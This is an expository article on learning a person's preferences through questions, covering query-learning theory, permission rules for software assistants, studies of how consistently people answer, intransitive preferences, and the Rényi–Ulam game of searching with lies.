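# Learning a person's preferences by asking questions when the answers may be inconsistent, missing or strategic

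## What does it mean to learn someone's preferences by asking questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. Economists study it because an auctioneer has to know what bidders value before dividing goods among them. Computer scientists study a closely related problem, query learning, in which a program works out an unknown rule by choosing which questions to ask. Both are relevant to AI because developers now train systems on people's judgements and let those systems act on people's behalf.

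The learner is the program that asks the questions, and the teacher (the "oracle" in much of learning theory) is the person who answers them. The target is what the learner is trying to recover, either a rule that sorts cases into acceptable and unacceptable or a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The learner usually knows the target's general form but gets everything else from the answers, so it inherits the teacher's mistakes unless the method detects them.

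### An assistant that learns what it may do

A software assistant that manages someone's email, files and shopping has to learn which actions its user permits. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. Some systems ask the user case by case, some offer a fixed choice such as always, once or never, and some accept a policy in ordinary language. Others predict what the user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected data-sharing decisions from 205 people and built a model that predicted such decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or about one error in every seven decisions.

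A toy version is enough to show how the theory works. Describe each action by four yes/no features: it can be undone, it is free, it is small (it touches a single item), and it is familiar (the assistant has done the same sort of thing before). The user's rule might be:

permitted = (undoable AND free) OR (small AND familiar)

Logicians call a rule of this shape a monotone DNF formula. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands", and each "and" is called a term. "Monotone" means that no term contains a "not", so giving an action one more of the listed features can never turn it from permitted to forbidden. For example, no monotone formula over these features can express the preferences of a user who objects to a familiar action because the assistant has already done it nine times today.

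### Three kinds of question

A membership query is a question about whether a single case falls under the target. For a human overseer, this means judging one action, such as whether the assistant may archive a particular newsletter. The approval prompts in commercial agents are membership queries, though they aren't called that.

In an equivalence query, the learner shows the teacher a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either approves it or gives a counterexample, a case on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. A user answers a similar query when auditing an assistant's whole policy. The assistant lists everything it believes it may do, and the user approves the list or points to something wrong or missing. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined both kinds of query and set a demanding standard of success called exact identification. The learner must stop and output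 a correct description of the target, and it gets only one guess. It must succeed whichever counterexamples the teacher picks, even unhelpful ones.

Both kinds of question are harder for a person than their definitions suggest. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect an expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposed testing the hypothesis on random cases instead. Membership queries are difficult because the learner has to invent the case. For example, a program that learns to read X-rays of possible tumours would have to produce artificial X-rays showing exactly the features being asked about.

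A comparison query offers two options and asks which is better, as when an overseer chooses between two drafts of the same reply. People find this easier than assigning numbers, and developers use such comparisons to fine-tune language models. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) showed in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* that comparisons can replace membership queries. Their algorithm learns finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence and put it in a class. It records an unknown where the classical method would record an answer, gathers constraints of the form "this sequence ranks above that one", and solves for the unknowns before proposing a hypothesis. The guarantee requires a perfectly consistent teacher and equivalence queries whose counterexamples come with the correct class. Comparisons alone would put the classes in order without settling which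 of them count as acceptable.

### What perfect answers buy

Suppose 1,000,000 rules are still possible and the learner may ask any yes/no question. It picks a question that splits the candidates evenly, so the answer eliminates half of them. After ten such questions at most 977 candidates remain, and after twenty only one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. No strategy can guarantee finding the rule in fewer than twenty questions, since nineteen yes/no answers form only 524,288 different patterns. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam described the guessing game in these terms and then asked how many more questions it would take if the other player could lie once or twice. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, traces this puzzle into modern learning theory.

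There isn't always a question that splits the candidates evenly. If there are a million candidate rules and each permits exactly one action, different from all the others, then a "no" to a membership query eliminates only one candidate. An unlucky learner has to ask 999,999 queries. Angluin's proof of this kind of bound uses an adversary, an imagined teacher who has not chosen a target and always gives the answer that eliminates the fewest candidates.

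With equivalence queries, twenty queries are enough, provided the learner may propose any hypothesis and not just one of the million candidates. Each time, it proposes the majority vote, a rule that permits whatever more than half of the remaining candidates permit. Any counterexample refutes at least half of those candidates. In the million-rule case, the majority vote permits nothing, and the first counterexample identifies the target.

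Keeping a list of every candidate is impractical for most realistic problems, but Angluin found a procedure for monotone DNF that doesn't need one. Suppose first that a user's rule has just two features: an action is fine if it can be undone and is free. The assistant begins by submitting the hypothesis that nothing is permitted. The user refutes it by saying, "You may archive that newsletter." Archiving one newsletter is undoable, free, small and familiar, so the assistant knows that these four features together are sufficient. It then starts using membership queries to remove features one at a time.

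| Feature removed | Case put to the user | Answer | Features still in the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | put a coloured label on one message, for the first time | yes | undoable, free, small |
| small | label the whole inbox, for the first time | yes | undoable, free |
| free | start a paid subscription that the user can cancel for a refund | no | undoable, free |
| undoable | empty the trash for good | no | undoable, free |

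The assistant can't drop either remaining feature, so it submits "anything free that can be undone", and the user approves. In total, the assistant has made two equivalence queries and four membership queries.

If the user's rule also has the second term, small AND familiar, the user instead replies at the last step that the assistant may reorder the weekly coffee, which costs money and cannot be undone. The assistant learns from two more membership queries that both features of the coffee order matter, adds the new term, and finishes with a third equivalence query. Learning a rule with m terms over n features takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 20 features there are over a million kinds of action, but learning a five-term rule takes at most 6 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries.

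Much of the method's efficiency comes from the counterexamples. Angluin proved that if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only a yes or no, some monotone DNF rules take exponentially many queries to learn. A later version of the proof uses shoes. A buyer is happy with any bundle that contains a complete pair, and also with one secret bundle made of a single shoe from each pair. Asking about a bundle with a complete pair reveals nothing about the secret one, and any other bundle gets a yes only if it is the secret one. With 20 pairs there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and a learner who can ask about only one bundle at a time tries about half of them on average. A teacher who can give the secret bundle as a counterexample ends the search in one reply. However, Angluin doubted that people could answer equivalence queries.

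### From permitted to preferred

A permission rule leaves open how much better one permitted action is than another. For that the learner needs utilities, and the usual bridge from comparisons to utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, the model puts the chance that the teacher prefers A at

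P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Under the logistic choice model, a person choosing between two options with equal utility has a 50% chance of picking either one. If one option's utility is higher by one unit, the chance of picking it is 73%, rising to 88% for two units and 95% for three. The chance depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding ten to every utility changes no prediction, and no set of comparisons can reveal the zero point of the scale.

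In this model, a teacher's mistakes also help show how much they prefer one option to another. If the teacher always picked the better option, their answers would reveal only a ranking. When they err at the rates in the formula, the answers also reveal the size of the gaps, because an option chosen 95% of the time must be preferred more strongly than one chosen 73% of the time. This works only if people's errors follow the curve.

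### Knowing enough to choose well

Recovering the whole target is often unnecessary. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) makes this point precise for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders value bundles of goods and a left shoe may be worth little without the right one. If each item is a yes/no feature and a bidder's valuation is the target, the auctioneer's question "how much would you pay for this bundle?" is a membership query whose answer is a number. The same framework applies to a single shopper with a software agent. In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm observe that people cannot give such an agent a formula that captures their preferences. They can, however, tell it what a particular holiday is worth to them.

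Elicitation differs from learning in its goal. The auctioneer wants to find the division of goods with the highest total value, which sometimes takes very little information. Suppose a collector will pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if any item is missing, and the only rival would pay at most $50 for everything. The collector should get the set, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know exactly what the other bundles are worth.

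Blum and colleagues also found preferences that have short descriptions but take far more questions to learn exactly than to satisfy optimally. Suppose a bidder is satisfied with any bundle of at least k items, except for one particular bundle of exactly k. Learning this preference exactly requires finding the exception, which can take at least 11,440 questions for 16 items. With two such bidders, the auctioneer can allocate the items optimally after 8 questions, by finding each bidder's k through binary search and then avoiding the exceptions.

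Learning preferences approximately can also be easier than finding the best choice, because a learner that is right about nearly everything can still miss that choice. Suppose 400 items are arranged in a 20-by-20 square. One bidder wants any complete row and the other any complete column, so they cannot both be satisfied, because every row crosses every column. Now suppose a coin is tossed for each item, and the first bidder will also accept the full set of heads and the second the full set of tails. Only that division satisfies both bidders, and finding it takes more than 500,000 value queries on average. But each bidder's preferences are easy to learn approximately from membership queries and random examples. Overlooking the heads or tails bundle causes little error unless that bundle comes up often, in which case the random examples will reveal it.

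Some of this hardness comes from limits on the questions the auctioneer may ask. Blum and colleagues regarded equivalence queries as unnatural in an auction and considered demand queries, in which the auctioneer sets a price for each item and asks what the bidder would buy. *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) allows a separate price for every bundle. With these stronger queries, any exact learner that uses membership and equivalence queries can be converted into an elicitation procedure, and the difficulty of the square disappears.

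Researchers still use descendants of these procedures as benchmarks. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) compared an auction version of Angluin's term-by-term method with a language model that opens with a question in plain English and infers the values it has not asked about. The classical method reached 75% of the best possible total value after ten interactions with each bidder, while the language model reached it after two. Language models also simulated the bidders, so the saving with real people remains unmeasured.

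Outside auctions, Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, offer a way to decide when to stop asking. Their learner keeps an upper and a lower bound on each unknown reward and computes the most it could lose by acting now. Say option X is worth between 6 and 9 and option Y between 2 and 7. Choosing X can lose at most 1, which happens if Y is worth 7 and X is worth 6. If that loss is acceptable, the learner can stop without knowing either value exactly. If not, it asks a yes/no question such as "is Y worth at least 6?", and a no means X is better.

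### How a teacher can fail

All these results assume a teacher who answers every question correctly. Bshouty's survey classifies the alternatives, first distinguishing omissions, where the teacher says "I don't know", from errors, where the teacher gives a definite answer that disagrees with the target.

Either failure can be a one-off or recur each time the question is repeated. A user whose finger slips will probably answer correctly the next time, but one who misunderstands what "archive" means will give the same wrong answer every time.

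Errors can be random, or they can be malicious, meaning that an adversary places them where they do the most harm. "Malicious" refers to a worst-case assumption, whatever the motive of the person answering. (Bshouty's "malicious model" also includes random errors.) The limit on errors may be a probability, a fixed number or a fraction of all the answers.

A wrong answer can be a mistake, or it can be strategic, meaning that the person knows the true answer but gives a false one to influence what the learner does next.

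## How consistently do people answer?

In the early 1990s Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to train a neural network to read handwritten digits by putting membership queries to people. A neural network sorts images by combining many weighted signals, and Baum's algorithm trained it partly on images that the algorithm generated. Baum and Lang had already tried this on artificial targets, where another network gave consistent answers, but the method failed when people answered the queries. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm typically produced a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers about such blurs were very inconsistent.

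The halving that makes queries efficient also caused the failure. A learner that knows one image is a 5 and another is a 7 gains most by asking about a case halfway between them. After ten such questions, the nearest 5 and the nearest 7 are so alike that a person can't tell them apart. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists consider this normal, because people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. An assistant that asked about ever finer borderline cases of a "small" purchase would have the same problem.

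Answers can be inconsistent in several ways. A user may approve an action on Monday and refuse the same action on Thursday. Two users may consistently give opposite answers. A single user may also prefer draft A to draft B, B to C, and C to A. Each kind of inconsistency needs its own measurement.

### One person, asked again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated the sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About half of the ratings changed, though often only in degree. In 14% of cases, the person endorsed the act one week and rejected it the other. This rate ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and 46% of participants never reversed a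 judgment.

A flip rate like this is not yet an error rate. Suppose a person has a definite view on every question and, each time, independently gives the wrong answer with probability p. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is wrong. That can happen in two ways, so the flip rate is

f = 2p(1 − p)

and, for a person who is right more often than wrong,

p = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2

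A flip rate of 15% therefore implies an error rate of about 8%, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% implies slightly less. The error rate is only a little more than half the flip rate because each flip includes one wrong answer and one right one.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions more often. They asked lay people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They presented six of the choices repeatedly, swapping the patients' sides and reordering their features. In the larger of two experiments, which kept 52 of its 82 recruits, three of the repeated choices had an answer nearly everyone agreed on, and people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided opinion, people gave their usual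 answer 86% to 88% of the time.

The remainder, 12% to 14%, is an error rate, while the similar figure for the sacrificial dilemmas is a flip rate. Boerstler and colleagues counted answers that departed from a person's own majority choice, which estimates p directly. An error rate of 14% corresponds to a flip rate of 24%, so people answered the controversial kidney choices considerably less consistently than the dilemmas.

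Careless clicking explains little of this. The kidney participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They were also slower when they departed from their usual answer. On one of the controversial choices, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they did so, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer.

Considered changes of mind don't explain much either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. Someone who changes a judgement after thinking it over should stick to the new one, but people who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Independent errors would produce that pattern. The wrong answer in a reversal would be as likely to be the second as the first, so half of all reversals should be undone in the next round. Participants who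 reported changing their minds through reflection or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

### Retests on AI outputs

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers had 87 people compare pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the user. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%. A flip rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%, far above the figure for the moral dilemmas. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because moving from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower.

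People who had first called one answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The sample was small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but the researchers still kept only the 291 strong preferences, out of 673 definite ones, for their reward model, a program that predicts which response a person will prefer. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which is better than it seems because the recorded answers contain errors. If people flip on 26% of their strong preferences when asked again, about 15% of their answers are errors, so even a perfect model of their real preferences would match only about 85% of the recorded answers.

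Answers were much steadier in other retests. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point, though that is a lenient margin on a five-point scale. The same annotators agreed only modestly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have been fairly consistent individually while applying different standards from one another.

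### Mistakes that a retest misses

A user can consistently give the same wrong answer, as the user who misunderstands "archive" does. Suppose this user's usual answer is wrong on 10% of the assistant's questions, and that they depart from their usual answer 8% of the time on every kind of question. If the assistant asks a question twice, the two answers differ about 15% of the time, whether or not the user has understood it, so the formula gives an error rate of 8%. The real error rate is about 16%, because the user is wrong 8% of the time on the 90% of questions they understand and 92% of the time on the other 10%.

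A retest therefore measures departures from a person's settled answer but cannot show whether that answer matches the target. To check that, the learner needs another source of information, such as the user's reaction when a message they thought they had deleted turns up in the archive.

The formula can also underestimate the error rate when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a person never errs on half the questions, and the other half are so close that the answers are practically coin tosses. The average error rate is 25%, but a quarter of the repeated answers will differ, and the formula converts that flip rate to an error rate of only 15%. The gap between easy and hard questions was smaller for the kidney choices, where people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the easy ones and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. It is still safer to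 apply the formula to easy and hard questions separately.

### When two people disagree

Most figures on the reliability of preference data measure agreement between different people. *TaP* (2025) sampled 300 prompts with two AI responses each and found that human annotators agreed on the better response nearly 80% of the time. If two annotators would give the same answer when neither erred, and they err independently at the same rate, they behave like one person answering twice, and the same formula applies. Agreement of 80% then implies that each annotator errs about 11% of the time, and agreement of 73% implies about 16%.

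The formula's estimate depends heavily on whether people really share a target. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial choices, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other. Two random answers would match only about half the time, so the formula would give an error rate of 47%. But individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, compared with about 59% for someone tossing a coin, which suggests that most of them knew which patient they favoured but disagreed with each other.

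With both a retest and an agreement figure, it is possible to estimate how much of a disagreement is noise. Suppose two overseers each flip on 15% of repeated questions. If their settled answers were identical, they would agree with each other 85% of the time. Suppose they in fact agree only 73% of the time. Where their settled answers differ, they will still match 15% of the time, because one of them slips. If d is the share of questions on which the settled answers differ, then

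0.85(1 − d) + 0.15d = 0.73

which makes d about 17%. The calculation can't show why they differ on those questions. They may hold different values, or one of them may have misread the instructions.

People who label AI outputs sometimes agree almost perfectly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, based on nine people's ratings of 300 AI responses. Such correlations tend to be high when the responses range from very bad to very good, because close calls then have little effect on the result. Agreement may also depend on the type of question. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators answered membership queries, judging whether a user's stated preference applied in each of 400 situations, and agreed on 99.25% of them. The cases may have been unusually clear, because the researchers had revised 112 of the situations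 beforehand. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

Averages over many people are steadier still. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements placed in chatbot replies, repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, and got nearly the same overall preferences from each half (a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect). Averaging removes most independent errors. If 25 people share a preference and each independently errs a fifth of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand questions. But the halves would match just as well if 60% of people consistently wanted one thing and 40% wanted the other. A developer who trains a system on the average will satisfy the majority, and the reliability score won't show that a minority disagrees.

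### Answers that contradict each other

If someone says they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can fit their answers, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. Economists call such preferences intransitive.

Ordinary mistakes also produce cycles. Suppose a person really ranks A above B above C and errs with probability p on each of the three comparisons. A cycle appears if they get only the comparison between A and C wrong, or only that one right. The two chances add up to p(1 − p), which is half the flip rate. A person who errs 8% of the time will produce a cycle in about 7% of triples, and one who errs 20% of the time in 16%. A few cycles are therefore poor evidence of intransitive preferences if each comparison has been made only once.

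In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for consistent, predictable cycles using five gambles, each offering a slightly smaller prize at slightly better odds than the one before. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. A person who ignores a difference of one twenty-fourth will take the larger prize in every neighbouring pair. But the odds of the first and last gambles differ too much to ignore, so the same person may take the smaller prize when comparing those two. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times. He found cycles when he counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it over the other more than half the time.

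Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences on any one occasion never do. Imagine an overseer who compares three drafts and cares most about accuracy on some days, brevity on others and tone on the rest. The overseer ranks them A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the remaining third. Each ranking is consistent, but over a month the overseer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce these figures, because it gives each draft one fixed utility.

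Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition. If a person always answers from some consistent ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time breaks this rule if they choose A over C only 70% of the time. B can outrank A at most 10% of the time and C can outrank B at most 10% of the time, so C can outrank A at most 20% of the time, less than the 30% observed.

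When they applied the condition to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants violated it by more than chance would explain. They then reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of answers violated the condition significantly, both from the same student, and chance alone should produce two or three. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting about 77% of the violations that the researchers simulated. *Risky decision making* lists two further attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern, neither of which found it.

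Still, passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person who follows a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half will choose each option in a pair equally often and pass easily. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna with a set of lotteries in which each one usually pays more than the next, and the last usually pays more than the first. Anyone who picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles they observed were real preferences and not mistakes. It seems that options built for the purpose can lead people into cycles, and that most apparent cycles elsewhere can be explained without cyclic preferences. Some may come from forcing people to choose, since Tversky's participants couldn't say that they were undecided.

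### What kind of noise?

The simplest assumption, that the error rate is the same for every question and every person, fits none of the repeated-choice experiments. Only five of the 52 participants in the kidney study gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated choices. On the controversial choices, some people scored 50% for consistency, the lowest possible score.

The Bradley–Terry model does better, because it predicts more errors near indifference. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and from that how far apart the person placed the two patients. On the controversial choices, people answered more consistently when the distance was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same relationship among 404 people who completed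 at least three sessions of kidney choices. In the model's units, a utility gap of 4.6 corresponds to giving one's usual answer 99% of the time, and a gap of 1.8 to giving it 86% of the time. This makes preferences harder to learn, because the close choices are also, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the ones that reveal most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Lang and Baum had the same problem with the digits.

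The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a person's utilities do not change, and this assumption fits the data less well. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible kidney choices, only six points more than models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers, because even models of a simulated participant who applied a fixed rule without error agreed on only 89% of choices. Independent noise could explain the rest, but it would not explain Keswani and colleagues' finding that sessions differ more the further apart in time they are. The trend is weak (a correlation of −0.12), but sessions were only about two days apart on average, so larger changes over months remain possible.

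This kind of drift matters most for the least steady people. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, its predictions for this group got worse as participants answered more questions. It is less clear whether a model should adapt to changes in people's answers, because we can't tell from the choices alone why they changed. Many of the steadier participants, for example, came to rely on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better evidence of their values, or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are.

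Evidence about question order is thinner, partly because of how researchers design retests. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention framing, passing emotions and social conformity as possible causes of instability, but they gave each participant the dilemmas in the same order both weeks. If the first dilemma influenced a person's answer to the second, it could do so again a week later and make the answer look stable. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled everything, so any effect of order in their data is mixed in with the other noise.

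In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another revised their opinion of working hours during the second comparison, after coming to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. In cases like these, a person's answers depend on what they have already been asked. Methods that choose each question based on earlier answers usually assume that this doesn't happen. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that such methods can do no better than random questions when preferences change drastically along the way.

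## How many extra questions does a limited number of lies cost?

People give wrong answers, and a learner usually can't tell which ones. The oldest analysis of this problem limits how many answers may be wrong but not where they occur. In the Rényi–Ulam game, the teacher picks one of N candidates, and the learner has to identify it with yes/no questions, knowing in advance that up to k answers may be lies. A lie here is any false answer, including an honest slip. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) notes that Alfréd Rényi had introduced the game before Ulam posed his puzzle.

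An assistant with 20 yes/no settings, such as whether to archive newsletters and whether to file receipts, has almost the same problem, because 20 settings make 1,048,576 possible profiles. If the user never errs, 20 questions are enough. To guard against one lie, the assistant could ask about each setting three times and believe the majority, which takes 60 questions. It could instead ask twice and add a third question only when the two answers disagree. Since that can happen only once, this takes at most 41 questions, compared with 25 for the best strategy.

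### Why one lie costs five questions

Suppose the learner asks q questions. The teacher may tell no lie or may lie in any one of q places, so each candidate could produce q + 1 different sequences of answers. No sequence may belong to two candidates, or the learner couldn't tell them apart. Only 2^q sequences exist, so N(q + 1) can't exceed 2^q. With up to k lies, the condition becomes

N × [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)] ≤ 2^q

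where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the q answers are false.

Twenty-four questions are too few for a million candidates and one lie, because the candidates require 25 million answer sequences and only 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, they require 26 million and 33.6 million exist. Two lies require at least 29 questions (436 million sequences out of 537 million), and three lies require at least 33 (6.0 billion out of 8.6 billion).

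The information theorist Elwyn Berlekamp found this counting bound in the 1960s while studying how to send messages over an unreliable line. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues prove it in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, using an adversary like Angluin's. For each question, the adversary counts the combinations of candidate and lies that would remain after a yes and after a no, then gives the answer that leaves more. Spencer (2003) notes in *LIAR!* that assuming a teacher who answers at random also proves the bound. With a million candidates, one lie and 24 questions, random answers would leave an average of 1.49 candidates, so some sequence of answers must leave at least two.

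Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee success. With five candidates and one lie, 5 questions meet the bound, since 5 × 6 = 30 is less than 32, but the learner needs 6 because five candidates don't split evenly. If the learner asks whether the right candidate is one of a given two and hears "no", three candidates fit the answer and two contradict it. With four questions left, these need 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 answer sequences, and only 16 exist.

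For a million candidates, 25 questions are enough. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy. The learner asks about each of the 20 settings once, which leaves 21 profiles: the one that matches every answer and the 20 that differ from it in a single setting. Question 21 asks whether the user's profile is on a list of 12, containing the matching profile and 11 of the others. If the answer is no, only 10 profiles remain. Each of them would mean the one lie has already been told, so four more questions are enough. If the answer is yes, the learner asks about a shorter list, containing the matching profile and four of the 11, and continues in the same way.

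Andrzej Pelc first proved the figure of 25, and Czyzowicz, Pelc and Mundici proved 29 for two lies in *Solution of Ulam's problem on binary search with two lies* (1988). In *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies*, Auletta, Negro and Parlati credit Negro and Sereno with 33 for three lies and give a strategy for 1,048,576 candidates and four lies that takes 37 questions, the fewest the bound permits. Hill, Karim and Berlekamp then solved the problem for every number of lies in *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies* (1998).

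### How the cost grows

Rivest and colleagues showed that the number of questions needed is

log N + k log log N + O(k log k)

with logarithms to base 2. The last term stands for a remainder no larger than some constant times k log k, however many candidates there are. The middle term is the cost of finding the lies, because locating one false answer among about log N answers takes about log log N yes/no questions. For a million candidates, log log N is 4.3. Squaring the number of candidates to a trillion doubles the honest search from 20 questions to 40, but by Pelc's formula the first lie then costs six questions instead of five.

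Knowing which way the lies go helps only slightly. Suppose a user sometimes clicks "allow" out of habit but never refuses by mistake, so only a yes can be false. According to Spencer, with at most k lies, the same number of questions can then distinguish about 2^k times as many candidates, which saves roughly one question per lie.

### Questions that people can answer

Few users could reliably say whether their profile is on a list of 12. If the assistant may ask about only one setting at a time, lies add many more questions. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, worked out exactly how many. To be sure of a setting, the learner needs k + 1 matching answers, because k matching answers could all be lies. An adaptive interview therefore takes 20(k + 1) + k questions. A questionnaire fixed in advance can't be adjusted when answers disagree, so it must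 ask about every setting 2k + 1 times.

| Lies allowed | Any yes/no question | One setting at a time, adaptive | One setting at a time, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| 2 | 29 | 62 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 83 | 140 |

The same multiplication occurs when each question can rule out only one candidate. Suppose there are a million possible rules, each permitting a different action. The learner needs 999,999 membership queries if the teacher is honest, but about two million if the teacher may lie once, because a single "no" then rules nothing out. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) studies questions that can each name only a limited number of candidates, and determines the number needed to within 2k + 1.

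Questions about a threshold, such as "would you pay at least $50?", work much better because thresholds overlap, so later answers help to expose an earlier lie. An answer about newsletters, by contrast, carries no information about receipts. Rivest and colleagues proved that threshold questions never need more than one question per allowed lie beyond the counting bound, so a learner can find one of a million prices with at most 26 questions despite one lie, or 31 despite two. Asking about several ranges at once can remove the extra questions. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) shows that, with three lies, questions naming up to four ranges can reach the counting bound whenever unrestricted questions can.

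A fixed questionnaire can also do as well as the best interview when one answer may be a lie, but only if some questions combine settings. The website Theorem of the Day gives seven questions that identify one of 16 numbers despite a lie, and *Ulam's Game and Error Correcting Codes* (Krieger, 2012) connects the method to the codes engineers use to repair damaged messages. In one version, the learner asks about four on/off settings, A to D, and then asks three check questions. The first is whether an odd number of A, B and D are on, and the other two ask the same about A, C and D and about B, C and D. A lie about a setting makes at least two checks fail, and the combination that fails identifies the setting. For example, a lie about A makes the first two fail. If only one check fails, the answer to that check was the lie.

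With 20 settings, five checks are enough, for a total of 25 questions. But for each check, the user would have to work out whether an odd number of about ten settings are switched on, and may well make the kind of mistake the check is supposed to catch.

### When lies are a share of the answers

Someone who makes one mistake in 25 answers will probably make more mistakes in 250. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) therefore lets the teacher lie in a fraction r of all answers. The learner can succeed with a number of questions proportional to log N if r is below a certain value. Above that value, no number of questions guarantees success once there are enough candidates.

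That threshold is 1/4 if the teacher sees every question before answering any, as in a fixed questionnaire. It is 1/3 if the learner can adapt each question to earlier answers and the limit applies only to the total number of lies. If the limit also applies at every point during the interview, the threshold is 1/2.

The teacher can defeat a fixed questionnaire by finding two candidates whose correct answers are as similar as possible and splitting the questions on which they differ, answering half to fit each candidate. Either could then be the target. The learner can prevent this only if every pair of candidates differs on more than a share 2r of the questions. A question separates the most pairs when it splits the candidates evenly, and even then it separates barely more than half of them. If there are many candidates, some pair must therefore differ on about half the questions or fewer,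 and the teacher can make that pair indistinguishable by lying in about a quarter of the answers. At exactly 1/4, the learner can still identify the target, but the number of questions grows in proportion to N instead of log N.

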